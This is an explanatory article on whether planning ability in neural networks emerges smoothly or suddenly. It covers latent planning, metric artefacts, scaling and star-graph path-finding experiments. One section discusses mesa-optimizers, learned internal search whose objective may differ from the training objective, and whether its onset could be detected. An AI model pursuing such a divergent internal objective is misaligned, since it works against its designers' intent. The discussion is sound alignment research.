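# Does planning ability in neural networks grow smoothly or appear suddenly, across training and model size?

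## What it means for planning to grow smoothly or appear suddenly

A neural network is a large function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training makes small adjustments to its internal weights (millions or billions of them) until the outputs do better on some objective. A language model's objective is to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. A game-playing agent's objective is usually reward. Neither objective explicitly includes planning, yet some of these networks learn to take future steps into account when choosing their current output. This ability might grow gradually during training and as models get larger, or it might be absent up to some point and present soon after.

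### A rhyme chosen before its line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, while it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could reach the rhyme in two ways. It could improvise, starting a line about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, which is roughly what researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the model, say they had guessed. Or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. The researchers found that components representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" component, the model wrote a different line that suited "habit". In a random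 sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which may mean that their tools missed some or that the model does not always plan.

Planning is choosing an action or token because of its predicted effect on later steps. For example, "like" appears in the middle of the line partly because "rabbit" is coming at the end.

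Lookahead, a weaker notion than planning, means computing something about a future step and using it now. It is one ingredient of planning and need not involve comparing alternatives. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) showed that the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents a good future move and relies on it in choosing the current one. The study followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network does consider more than one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences,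 and acts under their influence. A network could plausibly acquire lookahead well before it meets that definition, so two researchers using different definitions could agree on all the facts about a training run and still give different dates for when planning appeared.

The couplet is an example of latent planning, which happens in the network's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers). Written planning happens in generated text, such as a chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. If the model had first written itself a note about ending on "rabbit", that would have been written planning. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls the two types implicit and explicit planning.

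*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, so that it isn't claimed too easily. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a later word (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words leading up to that word so that they fit it (backward planning). In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well have an internal representation of Austin by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from producing "Austin". But this isn't backward planning, because the model would have produced "is" anyway. The rabbit couplet meets both conditions.

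### How researchers follow an ability

A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved partway through training. Researchers can give the same test to a series of checkpoints and plot the results. A plot of test results against training steps or model size is called a trajectory. If an ability appears between two consecutive checkpoints, the trajectory cannot show how quickly it developed.

A seed is the random starting point of a training run. Comparing runs that differ only in seed shows how much of a result is due to chance, but only for the thing that was retrained. Bush and colleagues trained each of their measuring instruments from five seeds, which shows that the instruments are stable but not whether a second agent would have learned the same thing on the same schedule.

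Training loss is the number that training minimizes. For a language model it is normally cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 on a token given probability 0.5, and 0.11 on one given 0.9. Because the loss is averaged over all tokens, a smooth loss curve is no evidence that planning developed smoothly. If planning matters for one token in a thousand, and the model's probability on those tokens suddenly rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls by only about 0.0006.

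A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues trained one to predict the square on which a piece would land two turns later (counting each player's move as a turn), and it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the accuracy came at least partly from what the network had learned. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model would not be planning.

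Showing that a network uses information it holds requires a causal intervention, which means changing an internal activation (deleting, boosting or replacing it) and checking whether the behaviour changes. Jenner and colleagues ran the chess network on a position and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activation for one square from the altered run into the original run. When that square was the landing square of the move two turns ahead, copying its activation in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the current move, copying the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

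### Three axes

A jump can appear across training steps, model size or compute (the total arithmetic spent on training), or planning depth (the number of steps ahead that a task requires the model to compute). People often confuse these, but a jump across one implies nothing about the others.

The training axis follows one network as it changes, while the size axis compares different networks that have already finished training. If a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) can do something that an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family cannot, that gap is not a sudden change inside either network. The larger one may have learned the skill slowly over its whole training. Along the depth axis, the problem gets harder.

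In *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), latent planning, where the model doesn't write out its steps, fails suddenly as the task gets deeper but improves little with model size. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several equally long paths running out from a centre, and the model must name the first step towards a marked endpoint. A small transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned the task at a depth of three steps but failed abruptly at four. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, reached only five after further training on the task. Language models that learned to write out their steps solved graphs of depth twenty, the deepest tested.

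### Score, behaviour and mechanism

Even on a single axis, the score, the behaviour and the mechanism might each change smoothly or sharply. The score is the figure that a benchmark reports. It depends on the behaviour, meaning the probability that the model gives to the right choice. The mechanism is the internal computation that produces this probability.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of the open model family Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a task where a model has to anticipate a noun to choose the right article before it. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". When the correct article was "an", the two smallest models always predicted "a", the middle ones improved smoothly with size, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

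If the probability of "an" rises in even steps from 0.1 to 0.9 across nine models, with "a" taking the rest, the behaviour changes smoothly. But on a metric that counts only the model's top choice, the first four models score zero and the last four get full marks, so the jump comes from the metric.

Parts of a planning mechanism can be present before they show up in a model's scores. Hanna and Ameisen found components for the planned word even in models that mostly got the article wrong. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which failed often, far fewer of these components were active on failures than on successes. When the researchers boosted the components to five times their usual strength in failed "an" cases, performance on those cases improved drastically. Much of the mechanism was therefore present in models too small to score well, but it was too weak or too rarely active to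 produce the right article.

A network can also have a working planning mechanism and still give the wrong answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles that a network had "forgotten" to distinguish between two explanations: the look-ahead has broken down, or it runs normally but is overridden. The paper's subtitle attributes the failures to learned priors overriding the look-ahead. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) defines emergence as a network first acquiring some general structure and then making sudden gains on several tasks, often after a delay.

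A sharp onset describes only the shape of a curve, which stays near its floor and then rises within a small part of its range. Mechanistic switches and gradual accumulation are possible causes of a curve. In a mechanistic switch, a different internal computation starts to produce the behaviour within a short stretch of training or model size. In gradual accumulation, the network steadily strengthens or adds components, without one computation replacing another at any point. A sharp onset does not establish a switch, as the nine imaginary models show. Switches can also produce a smooth curve. If a hundred narrow planning skills each switched on at a different time, their average would rise gradually.

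### What "phase transition" means

Papers on sudden learning often call it a phase transition. In physics, the term means an abrupt change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with many interacting parts. Physicists vary a control parameter, such as temperature, and track an order parameter, a quantity that shows which phase the system is in. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the example of water, whose density jumps at the boiling point.

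The order parameter jumps in a first-order phase transition, but in a second-order transition it moves away from zero continuously while fluctuations in the system grow without bound. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes this distinction and describes how the physics terms came to be applied to neural networks. Training time, learning rate or model scale stands in for temperature, and accuracy or some property of the internal representations stands in for magnetisation. Because the stand-ins can vary so much, "phase transition" can mean a leap in a benchmark score, a quick rise in a probability, or the formation of a new circuit inside the network, and writers often don't say which they mean.

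Strictly speaking, the sharp feature exists only in the limit of infinite size, which real networks can only approach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats emergence as a claim about a sequence of models and a specified observable, including the data and metric used. On that reading, "planning emerged at 14 billion parameters" is incomplete without those details.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) raises a different objection. It argues that emergence requires a new internal organisation that permits a shorter description of the system, whether or not the change is abrupt, and that a jump in accuracy is poor evidence of such organisation. One of the jumps it cites from the literature is in three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. That series has only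 three points, and the model grows more than thirteenfold between the last two, so almost any curve could fit between them.

### Why alignment researchers asked

The question matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because of an argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training yields a network that itself searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the worry is that its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. What counts is the internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, and it is not searching for anything. If the search arrives by a mechanistic switch, there is a point in training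 before which no such search exists, and in principle developers could look for that point. If it arrives by gradual accumulation there is no such point, and "does it search yet?" has only answers of degree. (Planning a rhyme would not by itself qualify, since nobody has shown an explicit objective behind it. Hubinger and colleagues also conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.)

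Their paper contains a toy model that shows what the answer might hang on. Let training supply *P* bits of optimization, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and let the environment contain *N* situations that each need their own policy. A network that performs *x* bits of search for itself costs training *f*(*x*) bits to build. Training spreads whatever is left over all the situations, so each one receives

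(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and search becomes the better option. Hubinger and colleagues leave *f* unspecified, but its shape determines whether search appears gradually or suddenly. If a little search is easy to produce and each further bit is somewhat harder, the best *x* rises steadily with *N*. If even a little search requires most of the machinery, the best *x* stays at zero until the environment is varied enough to make building that machinery worthwhile, and then it jumps. The formula also ignores the fact that real training has to reach search through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a significant part of a search algorithm might have to be present before it brought any gain.

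## How the choice of metric can create or hide a jump

The best-known claims of sudden ability concern model size, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists many of them. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. When the score for such an ability is plotted against training compute, it stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it, so extending the curve for the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models (2020) scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar improvement at 68 billion.

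A flat curve can mislead people about how larger models will perform. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without making the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

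Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring might cause some of these jumps. If a long answer earns credit only when all of it is correct, small improvements can look like one sudden improvement. For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, they measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers. The loss fell as models got larger, even among small models whose scores hadn't risen. They still thought all-or-nothing scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because some were on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and can't be partly right.

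### The mirage argument

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that metrics could explain the classification tasks too. Multiple-choice tests usually count only the model's top choice, which can turn a steady rise in the probability of the right answer into a jump, as it did for the nine imaginary models choosing between "a" and "an". This metric is discontinuous, meaning that it gives no credit below a threshold. On their account, the error rate per token falls smoothly as models grow, and the researcher's metric turns this into a jump. Using too few test questions or too few large models makes the jump look even sharper.

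They began with GPT-3, which was then available in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy on the longer answers rose suddenly with size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. This metric counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right, more often than chance would predict.

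Schaeffer and colleagues next went through the published BIG-Bench results. Of 39 metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence, and two of them (exact string match and the multiple-choice grade) accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a hand-annotated list. That percentage is weaker evidence if the same two metrics also score most of the tasks, since they would then account for most of the jumps under any explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues got better evidence by changing only the metric. They took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

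BIG-Bench also offers many chances to find a jump by luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations (the paper puts the total at about a million, which seems too high).

Finally, they deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They created a similar jump in transformers that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when the network classified every image in a short sequence correctly.

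These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every reported jump was created by a metric, and the paper disclaims that broader conclusion in its limitations section. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford HAI, an AI institute at his university, that the mirage was due entirely to the choice of metric.

### Fifty steps in a row

Plans are especially vulnerable to this effect, because one wrong step can ruin a whole plan. Suppose a plan has *L* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. The first two both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, the first three with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and the whole plan with probability *p*^*L*. For a plan of fifty steps:

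| Success rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the errors, and so does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99. But the first improvement adds about 7 percentage points to the plan's success rate, and the second adds about 25. If someone tests a series of models that each make half as many errors as the one before, and reports only completed plans, the early progress will be nearly invisible.

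There is a limit to how much of a jump this can explain. Write *k* for the loss per step, −log *p*, so that the plan succeeds with probability exp(−*Lk*). A success rate of 5% requires *Lk* to be about 3.0, and a success rate of 95% requires it to be about 0.051. So the loss per step has to fall by a factor of 58 between the two, however long the plan is. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

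*k* = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative

If α is −1, a 58-fold reduction in loss requires a model 58 times as large. If α is −0.5, the model must be about 3,400 times as large. A longer plan moves the rise to larger models but does not make it any steeper on the logarithmic axis that these plots normally use. If a score climbed from 5% to 95% when the model only doubled in size, compounding could not fully explain the climb, because the loss per step would have had to fall 58-fold, which would itself be surprising.

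The accuracies in the three-digit addition series mentioned earlier, 1%, 8% and 80%, correspond to −log(accuracy) values of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. This quantity fell roughly as *N*^−0.8 between the first two models and as *N*^−0.9 between the last two, so a single smooth power law would come close to matching both declines. Three points are only weak evidence for a power law, but a sudden change isn't needed to explain them.

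A small test can also hide a low success rate. A model that completes 0.5% of its plans will score zero about 61% of the time on a test of 100 plans (0.995^100), but less than 1% of the time on a test of 1,000. A zero on a small test could therefore come from either a model that can't plan or one that plans quite well at each step but rarely completes a plan.

Large gaps in size between the tested models can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. If the loss falls with parameter count *N* as *N*^−0.9, the larger model would score about 85% on a task where the smaller one scored 5%, and there would be no model in between to show that the rise was gradual.

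### When *p*^*L* is the wrong formula

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false but kept it because the resulting curves resembled the published ones. For planning, how the assumption fails can change the conclusion.

Errors tend to cluster, because a model that can't solve a puzzle will get many of its steps wrong. Suppose a model solves 90% of puzzles perfectly and gets each step right with probability 0.8 on the others. Its average success rate per step is 0.98. If errors were independent, it would complete 36% of its fifty-step plans, as the table shows, but it completes 90%. If the model improves by solving more of the puzzles perfectly, the share of completed plans rises linearly with average success per step. All-or-nothing scoring then adds no jump, so a jump in the completed-plan score would need another explanation.

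Models can also recover from errors. Suppose a model gets 5% of its steps wrong but later notices and repairs four out of five of those mistakes. Only 1% of steps then do lasting damage, so the success rate over fifty steps is 61% instead of 8%. A model could improve this much without getting any better at choosing steps. A metric that counted only first-attempt errors would then stay flat while the plans went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. How much this matters depends on whether the task allows wrong moves to be undone.

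The formula is least accurate when all the difficulty is in one early choice. Suppose the first step of a fifty-step plan is a choice among five routes, and every later step simply follows the chosen route. A model that guesses the first step at random and gets the rest right has an average success rate of 0.984 per step. With that average, the formula *p*^*L* predicts that the model will complete 45% of its plans, but it actually completes 20%. When the model learns to choose the right route, its plan completion rate rises from 20% to 100%, while its average success rate per step rises by only 1.6 percentage points. The step-by-step metric that removed the jump from GPT-3's arithmetic would hide the model's only improvement in planning here.

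The star graphs described earlier are tasks of this kind, since the model has to name the first step towards an endpoint. The abrupt failure of a small transformer between depths three and four is also hard to explain by compounding, because at a success rate of 0.99 per step, three steps in a row succeed 97% of the time and four succeed 96%. Wei and colleagues mentioned that a task requiring some number of sequential computations may need proportionally many layers, which could cause real thresholds in depth. If a network has too few layers for the computation, becoming more accurate at each step won't help it.

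Many tests of latent planning involve a single token, such as "a" or "an" before a noun, so *L* is 1 and there is no compounding. But the threshold on the model's top choice remains, so the multiple-choice part of the mirage argument still applies.

### Onsets that survive a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three language models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens, saving a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on twelve datasets and plotted the scores against pre-training loss. The points from all three models fell on the same curve, so models of different sizes with equal loss had about equal scores.

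Scores improved from the start on eight of the datasets, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on those four datasets. Loss falls as models grow, so a threshold in loss would also produce a threshold in size. Du and colleagues explain the jumps in Wei and colleagues' list this way.

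They then tested the metric explanation on MMLU and C-Eval by replacing accuracy with two continuous scores. The probability that the model gave to the correct answer stayed flat until the same threshold, then began to rise. The Brier score result was less clear because the score also improved before the threshold.

Du and colleagues attribute that early improvement to models no longer favouring one answer letter. For one four-option question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives 0.25 to every option scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question, so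 a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that a model has stopped favouring one letter. On MMLU and C-Eval, the score got below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold. Du and colleagues suspected that the same thing had happened in the LaMDA results that Schaeffer and colleagues used. They guessed that the Brier scores in that plot had been divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than chance on any of the four tasks.

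So some onsets remain under a continuous metric, but they may not be sudden. Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually after the threshold, which is compatible with an ability that grows slowly from nothing. Plotting performance against loss can also make an improvement look more sudden than it was during training. Loss falls quickly at the beginning of training and slowly later on, so an improvement spread over hundreds of billions of tokens near the end can fit within a small interval of loss.

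It's also unclear how much their result has to do with planning. Of the four datasets with a threshold, GSM8K is the closest to planning, because its problems take several steps and the models wrote out their working. But Du and colleagues report continuous scores only for the exam questions, so compounding could still explain the onset on GSM8K.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the mirage paper, identifies another complication, the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. The study covered five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed each question from the raw log probability of the correct answer to the final mark. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the raw log probability correlated strongly with training compute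 (above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions. Expressing the probability as a share of the total given to the listed options reduced that figure to about 40%. Using the Brier score did not raise it, and using accuracy lowered it further.

The reason is that the same probability for the correct answer can lead to different marks. If a model gives the correct option 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2, it gets the question right. If it gives 0.4 to the correct option and 0.6 to one wrong option, it gets the question wrong. Du and colleagues' thresholds could therefore depend partly on when the wrong options lose probability, and a continuous score that includes the wrong options is no guarantee against an irregular curve. (Correlation with compute is a measure of predictability, though, not of sharpness. An ability that appeared suddenly and stayed could correlate with compute quite well.)

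The raw probability of the correct answer is often a poor measure of planning, even though it changes more smoothly than the other metrics. Suppose a model has to choose "an" before "accountant". Early in training it gives "an" a probability of 0.001 and "a" 0.002, because it hasn't learned that an article belongs there. Later it gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The probability of "an" has risen 300-fold, but "a" is still twice as likely, because the model has learned some grammar but nothing about the coming noun. Du and colleagues make this objection to earlier work by Xia and colleagues, in which the correct options became steadily more probable during training but so did the incorrect ones, and the two separated only near the end. A metric for whether a model can tell a good plan from a plausible bad one has to compare the two, even if the resulting curve is less smooth.

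More recent work has added cases that a change of metric doesn't smooth out. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes language models whose performance on a suite of tests swings back and forth during pre-training, which the paper calls mode-hopping. The swings remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Performance on ten common datasets was stable throughout. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous statistics of a model's language, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. A single badly chosen metric is a less likely explanation for this result, but the statistics are not independent, because a model that starts to produce longer words will usually change its vocabulary too.

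*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, takes the position that continuous metrics remove some jumps and leave others. Some writers think the dispute is irrelevant. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that abilities are emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple components and can't be reduced to what each component does. Even if that is right, it would be equally true of an ability that developed over the whole of training, so it doesn't help decide whether a change is sudden or slow.

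### Smooth averages made of sudden steps

According to the mirage argument, a sharp curve is not enough to infer a sudden change. Inferring a gradual change from a smooth curve can also be a mistake. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark, 2023) offers a theory under which that inference would be badly wrong. As Schaeffer and colleagues summarise it, the data that language models learn from might consist of discrete subtasks, called quanta, and larger networks have room to learn more of them. If a task requires several quanta, a larger network is more likely to have learned them all.

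A simple version of the idea shows how sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose a network learns its quanta in order of usefulness, and the *k*th quantum matters on a share of tokens proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*a*), for some positive number *a*. Learning a quantum removes the avoidable loss on those tokens all at once. After *n* quanta, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of 1/*k*^(1+*a*) over every *k* greater than *n*, which for large *n* is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^*a*. This is a power law, the smooth shape that researchers see in real loss curves.

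Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such steps in real language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with many published checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. They tracked the probability of the correct next token on single prompts rather than an average over a benchmark. On a prompt that required the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, this probability stayed very small for much of training and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run. Larger models jumped earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal between runs that differed only in seed.

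A jump in probability could still be an effect of the measurement scale. A network computes its probabilities from internal scores called logits, and when the logit of the correct token rises steadily, its probability can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. A causal intervention makes the result more convincing. Transformers contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from at each position. Baherwani and colleagues recorded the heads' attention patterns just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. Imposing the patterns of 16 heads restored most of the missing performance.

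This is evidence of a fast internal change. But the transplant worked only because the earlier checkpoint already had most of the other machinery it needed, such as a way to turn the information it attended to into the right token. Parts of the ability had therefore existed for an unknown time before the attention patterns formed and the full ability quickly appeared. The tasks were copying, completing patterns and working out which of two people a sentence refers to, none of which requires planning.

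In a smaller experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer to predict sixteen output bits, each of which depended on three of the sixteen input bits. The total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops. Separating the loss into one curve per output showed that the drops came from the network suddenly learning which inputs a particular output depended on. These steps were visible in the total because there were only sixteen outputs, but the total would look smooth if there were thousands, learned at different times.

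Smooth improvement on a metric therefore does not prove that the underlying mechanism developed smoothly. To tell gradual strengthening from many small, sudden gains, researchers have to examine results on individual problems instead of the average, and then study the network's internals. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking any claim of emergence by using a continuous score where possible, separating problems by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them, and searching for a progress measure, which is a continuous internal quantity that changes before the visible jump. The checks on scores and prompts can rule out an artefact of the test, but only a progress measure tied to a known mechanism can show whether the computation changed gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals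 of neural networks, treats the search for such measures as a separate problem from detecting a transition.

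## Small transformers trained to find paths in graphs

In ordinary text, nobody knows how many steps ahead a model must look to predict a given token. With a synthetic puzzle, researchers can set that number, generate as many examples as they need, and record all of a small transformer's training. Most of this work uses the star graph described earlier, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). The answer can be a single token, so a jump can't be caused by compounding across tokens.

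### The star-graph task

A star graph has a source node at its centre and *k* branches of *m* nodes each. In this example, *k* and *m* are both 3:

```
      2 — 9 — 4
     /
    7 — 5 — 1 — 8
     \
      3 — 6 — 0
```

The model never sees the drawing. Its input is a shuffled list of edges, followed by the source and the target:

```
1 8, 7 3, 9 4, 7 2, 5 1, 6 0, 2 9, 7 5, 3 6   source 7   target 8
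```

The right answer is 5, the first node on the branch that ends at 8.

A model that has learned only which nodes touch the source can narrow the answer to 2, 5 and 3, and will be right a third of the time. The nodes near the source don't narrow it further, because the branches are equally long and the labels are random. Only the chain 5–1–8 connects the answer to the target, so to score reliably above 1/*k*, the model has to follow that chain in its activations before it produces its one token.

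This is easiest to do backwards. The target, 8, appears in only one edge, with 1. The other edge containing 1 leads to 5, which is next to the source. This direction has no forks, so the task requires lookahead but no comparison of alternatives. A network could therefore solve it perfectly without meeting the stricter definition of planning that Bush and colleagues use. If each branch had only two nodes, the answer would be next to the target and a network could find it with a single lookup, so Xu and colleagues test branches of three or more nodes. They treat *m* as the planning depth.

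Because chance level depends on the number of branches, they convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Skill is 0 for guessing at random among the source's neighbours and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% is therefore a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

### Failure under next-token training

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the whole path, which in the example is 7, 5, 1, 8. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, an architecture without attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs until it reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, it found the right path about 1/*k* of the time. To check whether generalization came late, they trained some of the models that needed less compute for 500 passes through the data,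 but these models still did not generalize.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing a model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it learns to predict the next one. Once the model has seen 7 and 5, it can find 1 by looking up the only edge leading outward from 5, and then find 8 in the same way. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut predicts every token except the first, the only one that requires lookahead. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund describes the cheat as absorbing all the supervision except that one token.

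Two experiments support this account. In the first, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a trained model a random neighbour of the source as its first step, and the model followed that branch to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target. In the second, they had models write the path in reverse, starting from the target, and even models trained from scratch learned the task.

But exploiting a partly revealed answer can't fully explain the failure. Xu and colleagues train their models to output only the first node, which removes that shortcut, and their small transformer still fails at depth four. It succeeds at depth three, which Bachmann and Nagarajan seem not to have tried. Their path lengths include the source, so a "length-5" path in their paper has a depth of four. In both failures, the model has to learn the entire backward chain from a single token.

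Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that next-token transformers do learn to write the path if they see enough graphs. The researchers generated new examples throughout training, up to 50 million per run, and repeated each experiment with ten seeds. The number of examples needed rose steeply with the size of the graph. Training the models to predict the edge list as well as the path helped a great deal. Bachmann and Nagarajan's result therefore seems to reflect how much data it takes to learn lookahead from one informative token per example, more than a limit on next-token prediction.

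### Success with a mixture of depths

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a very small network, with six layers and activations only 16 numbers wide, to look much further ahead. The task was again to name the next node on the way to a goal, but the graphs were more varied, with extra nodes and edges that make simple heuristics fail. The most important difference was that the training data contained every lookahead from one step up to a maximum, in equal proportions.

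After 883 million examples, the network was nearly perfect at every depth it had trained on. A network trained only on lookaheads of at most 12 steps also solved problems of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing deeper. A network trained on ordinary random graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five, because such graphs rarely require more than one or two steps, so it had seen few deep examples.

Saparov and colleagues then reconstructed a diagram of the network's computation for each of 2,000 inputs. To do this, they changed individual attention weights to see which affected the answer, and altered the input to learn what information each of those weights depended on.

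The algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found works on all the nodes in parallel. Take a chain A→B→C→D→E. In an early layer, the position for A records that B is reachable, and the position for C records that D is. In the next layer, A's position copies what B's position holds and now reaches C, while C's position reaches E in the same way. One layer later, A's position copies from C's and reaches E. The distance can therefore double at every layer, from one step to two to four. The algorithm explained how the trained networks handled nearly all inputs, and the same analysis did not find it in a network with random weights. In practice, the copying steps often extended the distance by less than they could have, and Saparov and colleagues suggest this is why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at lookaheads not far beyond that.

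Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that for *n* ≥ 3, a transformer with *n* layers and suitable weights can carry out a search that looks 1 + 2^(*n*−3) steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. Their proof that training finds a search algorithm covers only two-layer networks that learn from written-out searches.

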